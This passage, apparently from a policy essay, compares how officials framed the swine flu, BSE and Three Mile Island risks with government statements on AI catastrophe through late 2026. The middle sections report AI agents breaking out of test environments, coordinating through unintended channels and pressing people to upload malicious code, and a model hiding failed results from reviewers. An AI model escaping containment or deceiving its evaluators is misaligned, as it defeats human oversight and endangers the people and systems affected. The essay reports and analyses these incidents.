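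Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had happened in the government's swine flu vaccination campaign. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) write that the government had never tried anything like it. They describe the campaign as a qualified success in terms of numbers, since more than 40 million people received the vaccine. But the disease never reappeared.

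Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often paralyses and sometimes kills. After investigators linked the syndrome to the vaccine, officials withheld the remaining stocks. Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study that he had been in office for less than two weeks when he had to decide whether to release them. By then, the public health authorities had lost much of their credibility because of delays, legal complications and the side effects.

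A vaccine can pass its trials and still injure many people. Suppose a vaccine paralyses one recipient in 100,000, a hypothetical rate. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would probably produce no cases, but a campaign that reached 40 million people would produce about 400. Acting on a feared hazard can therefore create a new one, and a larger response exposes more people to it.

Fineberg told WNYC Studios many years later that he and Neustadt had found no basis for a political motive, although 1976 was a presidential election year. Many experts at the Centers for Disease Control, the national public health agency, thought the campaign was not yet justified, but the leaders of the health establishment felt compelled to protect the public. The British officials who played down BSE were also sincere, so good intentions evidently do not prevent officials from overreacting to a threat or playing one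 down.

Making the vaccine could still have been reasonable if there was even a modest chance of another pandemic like that of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for committing themselves to more than they needed to decide at that point, and for not setting out what later evidence would make them reconsider. Officials could have manufactured the vaccine first and decided separately whether to inject it, perhaps waiting for the virus to reappear. A serious argument against waiting was that influenza can spread faster than a government can vaccinate people. Still, agreeing in advance when to reconsider the plan would have let officials respond to months without a new outbreak.

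### Do warned publics panic?

British officials kept quiet about BSE partly because they expected people to over-react. Many officials have similar expectations, which sociologists have compared with what people do in disasters. Quarantelli (2001) points out in *The Sociology of Panic* that both ordinary speakers and specialists use the word "panic" widely. If panic only means fear, it is common, since anyone sane is afraid in great danger. But people who predict panic usually mean that a crowd will flee wildly or break down, which researchers have found to be extremely rare in community disasters.

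*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware studied more than 500 events and concluded that panic had very little practical importance in them. Panic usually involves few people, ends quickly and does not spread. It normally occurs only when people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. When escape is impossible, as in a sunken submarine, people tend not to panic. Mawson (2005) similarly found that mass panic is uncommon and that people in danger more often help one another.

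A warning about AI catastrophe would meet hardly any of those conditions. It describes no confined space or closing exit, and people could not escape extinction by running. An official who withholds such a warning because crowds might stampede has almost no evidence to support that decision.

But she may be worried about something else. The British government was trying to prevent an "over-reaction", which in practice would have meant people refusing to buy beef, not trampling each other. We can learn little about boycotts from research on how people flee fires and floods. The equivalent for AI might be investors selling shares, companies abandoning useful products or voters demanding a ban. Any of these could happen after an official warning, and some would be reasonable if the danger were large.

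The belief that people panic in disasters persists partly because people keep repeating it. Clarke, an American sociologist, blames both disaster films, which show terrified crowds climbing over friends and family, and officials, who encouraged the same image before the feared computer failures of the year 2000. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess asked how this belief affects the people in charge. They proposed that elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Their examples include their own research on the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001.

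The first of these relationships matters most for official warnings. Leaders who distrust the public withhold information that people need to protect themselves. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Mayor Bill de Blasio urged New Yorkers to go about their lives, and later said he had been trying to avoid panic. The handling of BSE also fits this pattern, especially the failure to tell the people enforcing the rules what the rules were for. The swine flu campaign does not fit the idea of elites panicking well, because many of the officials involved were reluctant.

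Clarke and Chess reasonably describe their argument as evocative, not definitive. They use examples chosen to illustrate that officials' fear of panic can do harm. They don't show how often it does, or how that harm compares with the harm from false alarms. The research on panic itself is much stronger because it covers hundreds of events that were not chosen to show officials' mistakes.

### The three cases compared

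| Case | How people in charge framed the danger | What it turned out to be | What the error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | A remote risk that the public might over-react to | A fatal disease that humans could catch | Weaker safeguards, possibly more infections, and a public that felt betrayed |
| Three Mile Island | Before the accident, plants that were safe enough; during it, an emergency that might require mass evacuation | Severe damage to the reactor but little escape of radiation | Intense, short-lived distress, mainly among workers and nearby families |
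| Swine flu | A possible repeat of 1918 that called for vaccinating nearly everyone | A disease that never reappeared | Paralysis and some deaths from a side effect, and lost credibility |

These cases cannot show which mistake is more common, because governments order inquiries when something has gone wrong, and people who write about risk choose the most memorable ones. Suppose officials judge 100 dangers to be remote, and each has a 2% chance of happening. About two will happen, and those two will get the inquiries. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that officials judge danger badly, although all 100 judgements were correct. Unrecorded false alarms distort the picture in the same way. For every swine flu campaign, there may be many precautions that cost little, averted nothing and left no report.

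Hindsight also makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. Southwood had no human cases to study in 1989, and nobody in 1976 knew that the virus would disappear. A person choosing how to respond to Jacob Coxon's warning about AI also doesn't know what the danger will turn out to be.

The societies that made these three mistakes survived them, so their governments could appoint committees, question witnesses and change their rules. Governments could do the same after many AI disasters, including an attack with a biological weapon or a loss of control that people managed to reverse. Human extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry or learn from it. For the same reason, the physicists who reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, had to reach their answer before anyone switched it on.

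## How have governments spoken about AI catastrophe?

What officials say about AI catastrophe has changed often since 2023 and has not always matched what they do. Twenty-eight countries signed a document that year that called such a catastrophe possible. By September 2026, the president of the United States, one of those countries, had called the fear of it a hoax. Yet in December his administration announced that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

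### Bletchley and the House of Lords

The United States, China, the European Union and others signed the *Bletchley Declaration* (2023) at an AI safety summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and about systems that stop doing what people want, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration gives no probabilities and does not mention extinction.

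The declaration mostly uses the hazard framing, judged by the four questions. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base their policies on it, with help from companies, researchers and civil society. They did not say what finding would lead them to restrict anything. They also welcomed efforts to foster "public trust and confidence in AI systems", which is an aim of the anxiety framing.

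The British government set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of the research on AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explained that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. Officials did not want the country to be "caught off guard" by progress in a highly uncertain field.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, treated AI catastrophe as both a hazard and a public fear in a speech the week before the summit. He gave a rough estimate of the danger when he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and "unlikely" cases. He then advised people on how to feel about it, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that he did not want to be alarmist.

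In February 2024, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee considered catastrophes that would kill thousands of people in Britain and cost tens of billions, and judged such an event unlikely within three years. It wrote that there was "no cause for panic" about existential risk, which it was almost certain would not materialise within three years and thought highly unlikely to do so within a decade.

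On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. If the committee used the phrase that way, it allowed a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years, which is close to the figure of more than 10% that made Evan Hubinger's warning so alarming in 2026. The members probably had a much smaller chance in mind, since they thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, but readers can't tell that from the phrase alone.

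The committee also noticed that nobody had agreed on warning signs for rapid and uncontrollable growth in AI capabilities. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe could happen and which indicators would give warning of it. Among the official documents discussed here, this request comes closest to establishing in advance what evidence should change policy. Even so, the members hoped that concern about existential risk would decline and did not want it to distract ministers from AI's benefits and more immediate harms.

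### New names in 2025

JD Vance, the new American vice-president, took a different tone at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told delegates that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He did not claim that the technology was harmless, and he said that not all safety concerns would be dropped. But he neither estimated the danger nor gave evidence that it was small. "Hand-wringing" describes the people who worry, so Vance was using a version of the anxiety framing in which officials dismiss the fear without measuring it.

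Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing statement. The British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security, which was almost the opposite of Vance's complaint.

Three days after the speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. This narrower remit made catastrophic misuse more central to the institute's work, so the loss of the word "safety" does not show that the government had stopped worrying about catastrophe.

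Kyle gave one reason about the hazard and one about public opinion. He pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and he wrote that the new name matched "public expectations" of such a body. At the end of the letter, he cited a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government did not know the full extent of those risks and could not ignore them.

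In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still kept the job of testing AI models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Unlike a warning about biological weapons, a warning about extinction can't meet that standard of evidence beforehand.

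The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) a month later. Most of it concerns how to build AI faster and sell it abroad, but it also acknowledges that people poorly understand how the most advanced systems work inside, and it calls for research into understanding and controlling them. It recommends that the government test those systems for national security risks, including help with weapons. It also attributes the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly to distrust. The plan thus contains a good deal of hazard assessment, although Vance had told an international audience five months earlier to stop wringing its hands.

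### Washington in September 2026

Both governments faced much more prominent warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI might kill everyone. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote a long essay arguing that the industry must slow down to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and called this unacceptable.

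President Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction, but he was concerned about China. According to Constantin, he said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, and he put its lead at about a year. Trump therefore named a danger and gave a number, as the hazard framing requires, but the danger was losing a race. The two dangers may require opposite policies, because slowing down to prevent a loss of control would shorten the US lead.

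Four days later, Trump called the recent concerns a hoax and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, 2026, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*). He dismissed the warnings and accused the people giving them. Such a conspiracy theory can be tested, at least in principle, by asking what those people stood to gain. Coxon had just given up his job. Amodei and Altman run companies that could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, although a general slowdown would also cost both companies money.

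Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was asking the public to trust a person, without telling them anything about the systems. In the same message he said that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and he named Amodei. This seems to imply that the danger was not entirely made up, unless he meant bad things of some other kind.

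Vance was more careful. Asked about the warnings, he said there were risks with any technology but added, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." By Sunil's account, he also said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. His remark about being scared treats the warnings as a matter of public fear, but in the rest he accepts that there are risks to assess. These views are consistent, because people can take precautions against a risk without being frightened of it.

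He also felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He had raised the same suspicion in Paris. Officials are right to ask whether a warning serves the interests of the person giving it, and they should want independent evidence if it does. But a company's motive doesn't determine whether its systems are dangerous, just as a solvent might cause cancer even if a chemical firm lobbied for strict rules on it to ruin a competitor.

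On 29 September, two weeks after Vance spoke, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use it. The term had a much narrower meaning in Coxon's warning. An American official who now promises to make Super Intelligence safe could be referring to any AI, including a chatbot on a phone.

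The companies' commitments under the accord are voluntary and had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

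An audit checks whether something is wrong, so the administration had begun to do part of what treating AI catastrophe as a hazard would involve. This does not show that anyone in the White House privately believes in a risk of extinction, since the audits could be meant to prevent cyberattacks or theft, or to calm investors and voters. If a company can ignore what its auditor finds, the audit will mainly reassure people.

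### London from September to December 2026

The British government had begun preparing before the September warnings. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

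That summer AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, repeatedly did things their operators had not intended. In early September the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which mentioned OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. He published a written statement three days later, on 7 September, the same week Coxon resigned.

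*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) is close to a pure example of the hazard framing. It described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant to give them. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. The statement also reported the institute's finding that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every five months, which works out at more than fivefold in a year.

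Narayan was just as specific about the reasons not to be too alarmed. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models believed they were in a simulation even after they had reached the real internet. He wrote that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented what happened. Readers can check this kind of reassurance because it depends on stated facts about the systems.

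He also reported that every organisation the agents affected had met its country's cybersecurity standards. Most of the measures that would have helped were for the agents' operators to take. Hospitals and ministries can follow every rule that applies to them and still depend on how carefully an AI company runs its tests.

Narayan wrote that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security, but he did not predict a catastrophe. He promised to monitor the risks and do more where required, without saying what would require it. Even this document partly uses the public-fear framing. It says that Britain needs "confidence in and understanding of" AI to benefit from it, and it ends by promising to approach the challenge with confidence and urgency.

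Narayan's language varied more after the warnings became front-page news. On 23 September he told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping every possible intervention under consideration (Narayan, 2026). The committee was planning a hearing on "trust and AI security", so its members also wanted to discuss the danger and how people felt about it.

A few days later a journalist asked Narayan about Coxon's claim. He replied that when people in the laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan was nevertheless more focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that exceed their instructions. He thought the logical steps from those risks to an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". This is a useful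 argument about the hazard because critics could answer it by setting out the steps and showing that each is more likely than he thinks.

Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that the AI minister wanted the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Those words describe moods, so the middle ground between them would be the same whether the chance of extinction was 10% or one in a million.

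He also said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train the necessary models there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer who spoke to Breese (2026) for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* thought he was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on other people's work without permission may be sued, but that is not a ban. In any case, British copyright law would not protect British people from a system built in California. Narayan had likewise written in his September statement that no country could address these risks alone.

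In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) treated AI as both a public fear and a hazard in a single passage. He said he understood and shared people's anxiety about their jobs and their children's future, and that the government took the "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees extremely seriously. His first examples of action were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a ban on social media for children under 16. These bans address real harms but would not make a loss of control less likely.

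Narayan made a better argument elsewhere in the speech when he said early laws to protect children in British factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833, he said, it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He compared this with the more than one hundred technical experts at the AI Security Institute. An institution with that expertise can check whether a warning is true and whether a company is keeping its promises. Narayan also said the government would legislate "wherever necessary", which was a change of tone from the remark about bills, though he did not propose a bill.

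### The institute's letter

On 29 November, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the letter's central sentence, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, they said they believed, though they "remain[ed] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm.

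*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. De Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

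This evidence supports the claims that control is difficult and that testers may not see a model's normal behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that control will fail. A company can let AI lead a quarter of its research while people still check the results, and a model that hides its mistakes in a test may not be able to hide them for long in use. The two directors gave no probability for the outcome and did not write about extinction, but they warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A government that waits for such evidence may get it too late to act.

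Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He told them that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and called this a dangerous tipping point. British ministers had been less open about what the growing evidence on BSE meant.

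Burnham also said that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Sunak had said almost the same thing in 2023. Both prime ministers seem to have thought that a warning needed to come with reassurance, although research on frightening messages gives little reason to think a plain warning would backfire.

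Burnham based part of his case on a cyberattack that had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline the previous week. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks show that people are misusing AI now, but they give MPs little evidence about whether AI will soon build itself without human control. A listener could easily take the current misuse as proof that it will.

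In an interview two days after the hearing, Narayan suggested that he was worried about extinction, according to Lynch. In September he had thought extinction would require a long chain of doubtful steps. The institute's letter may have changed his mind. He may also have still considered extinction unlikely but found it easier to admit his worry after the prime minister's speech.

### Brussels and Beijing

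European officials have consistently spoken of AI catastrophe for longer than American or British officials have. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the EU called for global rules on AI. By then it also had a law, the AI Act, that imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

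In China, a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. It lists ordinary risks such as faulty data alongside the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. It gives no probability for a takeover attempt of this kind.

In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay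 is not a law, and readers outside China can't easily tell whether it is meant to report what the leadership believes, prepare officials for new rules or make China look more responsible than the United States.

### What officials said and what they did

The table applies the four questions to the American and British governments in autumn 2026. It covers actions as well as words.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
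|---|---|---|
| What did officials study? | A federal centre tests models for security risks, but Trump cited no study when he dismissed extinction | The AI Security Institute tests what models can do and whether people can control them |
| What would count as success? | Beating China, with a public that isn't scared | Humans keep control of AI, and the public is confident in it |
| What evidence would change the policy? | None named, although auditors may soon supply some | None named, and the institute warns that clear evidence may come late |
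| Whom did they ask? | The companies that signed the accord | The institute and the heads of leading AI companies |

The British and American governments differ much more in how they speak about AI than in what they have done. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's dismissal of guardrails. Yet by early December the American government, despite its talk of a hoax, had obtained dated promises from six named companies. Burnham had created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the British government had put another £500 million towards testing AI and defending against cyberattacks. But he had only asked the companies to be open and responsible and offered them the institute's help with testing. The cybersecurity bill he was promoting mostly puts duties on organisations that attackers might target, such as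 hospitals and energy suppliers, and not on the developers of the most capable AI.

This is partly because most of the AI companies are American, so a US president can get their chief executives to sign something more easily than a British prime minister can. Burnham's main proposal is therefore for the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027.

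The compact proposed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) would rest on four principles. Three of them would make the hazard smaller or easier to see: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The remaining principle is that "the public can be confident AI is a force for good" and is kept out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Public confidence may follow if AI really is safe and useful, but a government could also raise confidence by advertising, without reducing the danger.

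Neither government has told the companies what would make it stop them. Vance wants to regulate intelligently and Narayan is ready to legislate wherever necessary, but either position could mean acting tomorrow or doing nothing for years. The fictional minister who opened an inquiry had an easier job, but she named two findings in advance.

Burnham can first seek support for his principles at a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the meeting begins. But Ahmed writes that the White House has reportedly warned the other members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

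## Is the worry itself the problem?

The minister who reassures the public would have the better plan if an AI catastrophe were very unlikely and the fear of one were doing real damage. Many critics of the extinction warnings think both are true. They trace the fear to media panic, old films or the AI companies' publicity, and they blame it for distress, hasty laws and neglect of the harm AI already does.

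### A moral panic

In a *moral panic*, people become outraged about a supposed threat to society's values, and the outrage far exceeds the harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described how one usually develops. The media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the culprits, experts offer remedies, and governments introduce punishments or surveillance that often outlast the panic. The culprits, whom Cohen called "folk devils", tend to belong to marginal groups. A *technopanic* is a moral panic about a new technology, such as the alarm over teenagers sexting.

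Parts of the September 2026 debate fit this pattern. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, notes that a junior researcher's resignation set it off, although others had been making the same claims for years. But Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, think Cohen's pattern is inverted here, because alarm about AI comes mainly from the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies building it, and the folk devil is an imaginary all-powerful machine. They also complain that the word "AI" covers so many kinds of software that people blame a single being for what particular companies do. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, talk of "rogue" agents drew attention away from the company's security failures.

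That is a fair point about blame, but it has little bearing on the hazard, since the agent has escaped even if poor security is at fault. Calling outrage a moral panic also requires an estimate of the harm, because the term applies only when the outrage greatly exceeds the harm. Cohen's stages can't replace that estimate, because real dangers also produce headlines, condemnation, expert advice and new laws, as BSE did after March 1996.

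People who argue about extinction in public mostly disagree about the hazard too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests may have unstated motives, but an investigator could look into the reasons they give.

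### Films and the Cold War

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, assumes that warnings of AI catastrophe are false. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls them "nonsense with no basis in fact" and asks why people repeat them. His main answer is nuclear war, which he considers the only existential danger technology has ever created. Nuclear war inspired decades of films about science out of control, such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic institutions after events such as the 2008 financial crisis, and the large audiences that frightening stories attract online.

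Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly thought that popular ideas about AI came from science fiction. One remarked that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Suppose a mother keeps her son off the park pond because she once saw a film in which a boy drowned. The film isn't evidence about this pond, so the park officer shouldn't treat her fear as evidence of thin ice. But the ice may still be thin, and the officer has to drill to check. Lewis may have explained why someone who knows AI only from films fears it, but his explanation doesn't address other evidence, such as the agent that broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026. His explanation is also awkward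 because the nuclear films were about a danger he accepts as real.

Lewis makes a better argument from failed predictions. Writers in the 1960s and 1970s forecast mass famine and said the planet could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion. If most past warnings of catastrophe were wrong, that is a reason to start by assigning a low probability to a new one.

However, Lewis picked his examples because they failed. No such list could include a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to compile it. One of his examples also arguably didn't fail. He mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed seven million in three years, but the World Health Organization has estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

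### The companies' interests

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives emphasise future dangers to make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make it seem that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with the American cigarette executives who decided in December 1953 to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. The paper also notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed it.

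Ball likewise accuses the industry of setting the terms of the debate by presenting AI as the work of men so clever that their creation is bound to be dangerous. Luccioni and LaCroix add two commercial motives. A company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also advertising how powerful the product is, and expensive licensing rules could keep smaller competitors out.

Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than hatching a plan in secret. Even this weaker account doesn't easily explain some of the facts. The moratorium letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, not an AI company. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

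Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point to whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from warning officials about safety risks. A company that profited from alarm would have had little reason to do that. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.)

The public is not satisfied with AI companies either. In a national poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and that 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

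A company's interests should still affect how much weight its warning gets. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real, and a company then warns her about it. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, she should stay at 5%. If the company was twice as likely to issue it if the danger was real, she should move to about 10%. She has no reason to go below 5% in either case, so showing that a warning is marketing is not enough to show that the danger is small.

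### The comparison with Covid

Michael Lind is mainly worried about what frightened governments will do. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle any threat from AI. He would regulate AI separately in fields such as medicine and national security, because "there is no 'one' AI". In support, he cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

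Khan agrees with him less than he suggests. She wrote that AI companies are not exempt from existing law, but also that officials "can and must" pursue new efforts while enforcing it.

Covid is a poor example of an imaginary danger, because it killed millions of people and any over-reaction was to a real hazard. The comparison works better as a warning about the harm haste can do, and the 1976 swine flu campaign is a stronger example of that because the epidemic never came. Even in that case, Neustadt and Fineberg objected to how much officials committed to at once, not to their taking the virus seriously. A government could heed that criticism and still investigate AI catastrophe urgently.

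Existing law is also limited because courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, which would be no help with extinction. Khan notes, however, that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous or unvetted products.

### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made similar complaints. They worry that talk of extinction diverts limited attention, money and political effort from people whom AI is already harming through biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation.

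Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects then supposedly distract from current harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of the steps. For instance, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of existential risk. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are real, because a method that reduces bias may do nothing about extinction.

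*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether the warnings distract ordinary people. The two political scientists published their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

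After reading the extinction headlines, people rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

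So people seem able to worry about more than one thing at a time, at least just after reading a few headlines. But institutions might be distracted in ways that the public is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. An engineer who spends the year testing whether AI can escape human control can't spend the same year checking hiring software for bias. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, now leaves bias to others, which is a loss if those others lack the staff or money to do the work.

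*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. This is a good reply to the *Nature* editors for a government that can expand its budget. But a regulator with twelve staff still has to choose between the risks, and it can't choose well without some idea of how large each one is.

### What polls and message tests show

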